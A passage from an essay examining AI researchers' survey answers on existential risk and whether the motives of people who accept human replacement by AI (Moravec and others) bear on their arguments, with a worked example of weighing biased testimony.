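In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. A researcher might leave out human extinction because she thinks it won't happen, because something else worries her more, or because she wouldn't mind it, and the answers don't show which.

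One version of a question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. These figures measure how likely respondents thought such an outcome was, not whether they would welcome it.

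The result also depends on who is asked. When the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly reworded version of the question, the median answer was about 50 percent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and the same is true of the guests at Faggella's symposium and at the Silicon Valley dinner in The Guardian. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* states that successionist ideas "have gradually gained momentum", but it cites only Samuel's article for this, and Samuel was describing the symposium.

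Such gatherings are proof that supporters exist, but very weak evidence of their share of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written AI papers in just over four years. If one in a thousand of them accepted human replacement, there would be about 165 supporters, enough to fill a small theatre. A survey of 4,260 researchers would include about four.

A useful survey would have to describe the replacement in some detail, including whether anyone dies early, whether people have agreed to it and whether the machines are conscious. If it asked only whether it is acceptable for AI to replace humanity, someone who hopes to upload himself and someone who wouldn't mind a massacre could both say yes.

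### What a motive can prove

Platt wondered which came first, Moravec's wish to become more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. Moravec suggested that his mother's love had made him confident, then joked that his endorphin levels might have been "misadjusted early on in life". Either answer might explain his cheerfulness but has no bearing on whether he was right.

Suppose a train has crashed, and a father who can't bear to think his son was aboard insists that he missed it. The son may well have missed it. To find out, you would telephone the son, since you would learn nothing about where he is by studying his father's feelings.

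In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci argued that the religious parallel "call[s] into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He thought Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and he doubted that software for suggesting email replies would lead to godlike machines. But he granted that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike prophets, could point to measurable progress. That progress turned out to be a better guide than the parallel. Eight years later, AI systems that can write emails also prove research-level theorems. Nobody has uploaded a mind, and perhaps nobody ever will, but that depends on brains and computers, not on Moravec's religious background.

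A motive affects how much weight we should give to someone's opinion. In the invented figures below, we start out thinking an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and then learn that somebody accepts it.

| Who accepts the argument | Chance of accepting it if sound | Chance of accepting it if unsound | Our new estimate that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing at stake | 40% | 10% | 80% |
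| Someone who wants it to be sound | 40% | 30% | 57% |

The second person's agreement is much weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence against the argument. If wishful thinking made them equally likely to accept the argument whether or not it was sound, their agreement would leave our estimate at 50 percent, and we would have to examine the argument ourselves.

Opponents of replacement have motives too, since they want to live and natural selection has favoured creatures that cared about their own survival and their young. If a self-interested origin refuted a belief, it would refute both the engineer's belief that humanity needn't survive and the belief that it should.

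A woman's wish to live may explain why she thinks it would be bad to kill her, but it is also a large part of why it would be bad. The engineer's wish for an easy conscience, by contrast, does nothing to make the machines worthy successors. This difference matters less if everyone dies peacefully of old age. In that case, people who think a world of happy machines would still be worse without humans can't rely on anyone's wish to go on living, and they have reason to ask whether they are merely fond of their own kind.

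Supporters' motives for accepting the case for replacement are a reason to examine it carefully, but they don't show that it is false. Kulveit's three conditions suggest checking whether the builder's work makes the outcome better, whether the outcome is inevitable and whether the future would be good. Moravec's assurance that the takeover would be "swift and painless" is a good place to start, because it is very comforting and he gave little reason for it. Kulveit also warns that supporters may defend the modest claim that some kind of succession could one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good.

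People who want humanity to survive should examine their own favourite claims just as carefully. Kulveit, who is on their side, thinks two of them are unsafe to rely on: that AI will never be very capable, and that no AI could ever matter morally.
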